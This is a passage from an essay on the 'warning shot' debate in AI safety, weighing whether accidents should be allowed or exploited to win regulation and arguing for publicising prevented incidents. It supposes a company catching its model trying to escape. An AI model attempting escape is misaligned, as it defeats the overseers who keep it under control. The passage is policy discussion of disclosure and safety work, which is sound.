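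Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents or standing by during them. They want people to put more effort into turning an accident into good policy after it happens. They point out that nobody does everything possible to prevent every accident, so choosing to work on something else doesn't count as allowing one in the morally important sense.

This reply works for someone who chooses to draft laws instead of testing models, but it is much less convincing for a company that has a working safeguard and leaves it switched off. The company knows that it could protect people, and those people reasonably expect it to. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a distant goal that may never be achieved and may turn out to have been unnecessary.

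Sterri and Skjelbred suggest relying on unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, unions and angry voters might demand a ban without anyone dying in an accident. But they recognise that rapid job losses would do serious harm too, and could strengthen authoritarian politicians or lead more skilled people to misuse AI. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this approach would work. Resistance to machines has usually delayed them rather than stopped them, though there are exceptions, such as New Jersey's continuing ban on drivers pumping their own petrol. A European ban wouldn't bind China or the United States, and AI would become harder to remove as more businesses came to depend on it.

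There is also a practical objection, which Sterri and Skjelbred point out: people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to use it to argue for safety. If a safety group had known about a dangerous fault and kept quiet, officials would have good reason to ignore its advice afterwards, and the group would have damaged the trust that makes preparatory work valuable.

Even groups that never allow an accident can lose trust if they seem to want one. They may be tempted to describe every odd result as a near-disaster, and people who have heard too many false alarms may ignore a real one. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that some critics already think AI companies have exaggerated signs of dangerous behaviour in their models.

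Early actors can avoid much of this problem by publicising the accidents they prevent. The thermostat argument assumes that nobody hears about the danger when safety work succeeds. But a company that catches its model trying to escape can publish what the model did, and outside auditors can check the account. Guest and colleagues also want researchers to say whether a method is likely to keep working on more capable models, so that success today doesn't make people complacent about later models. They worried about a false sense of security, but expected alignment work to be very beneficial if people took precautions like these.

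A report of a prevented accident will probably frighten people less than an actual accident would, but it can reach the officials who write the rules without anyone having to be hurt. A law requiring companies to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face, including attempts they had stopped, would let governments learn from failures that might otherwise stay secret.
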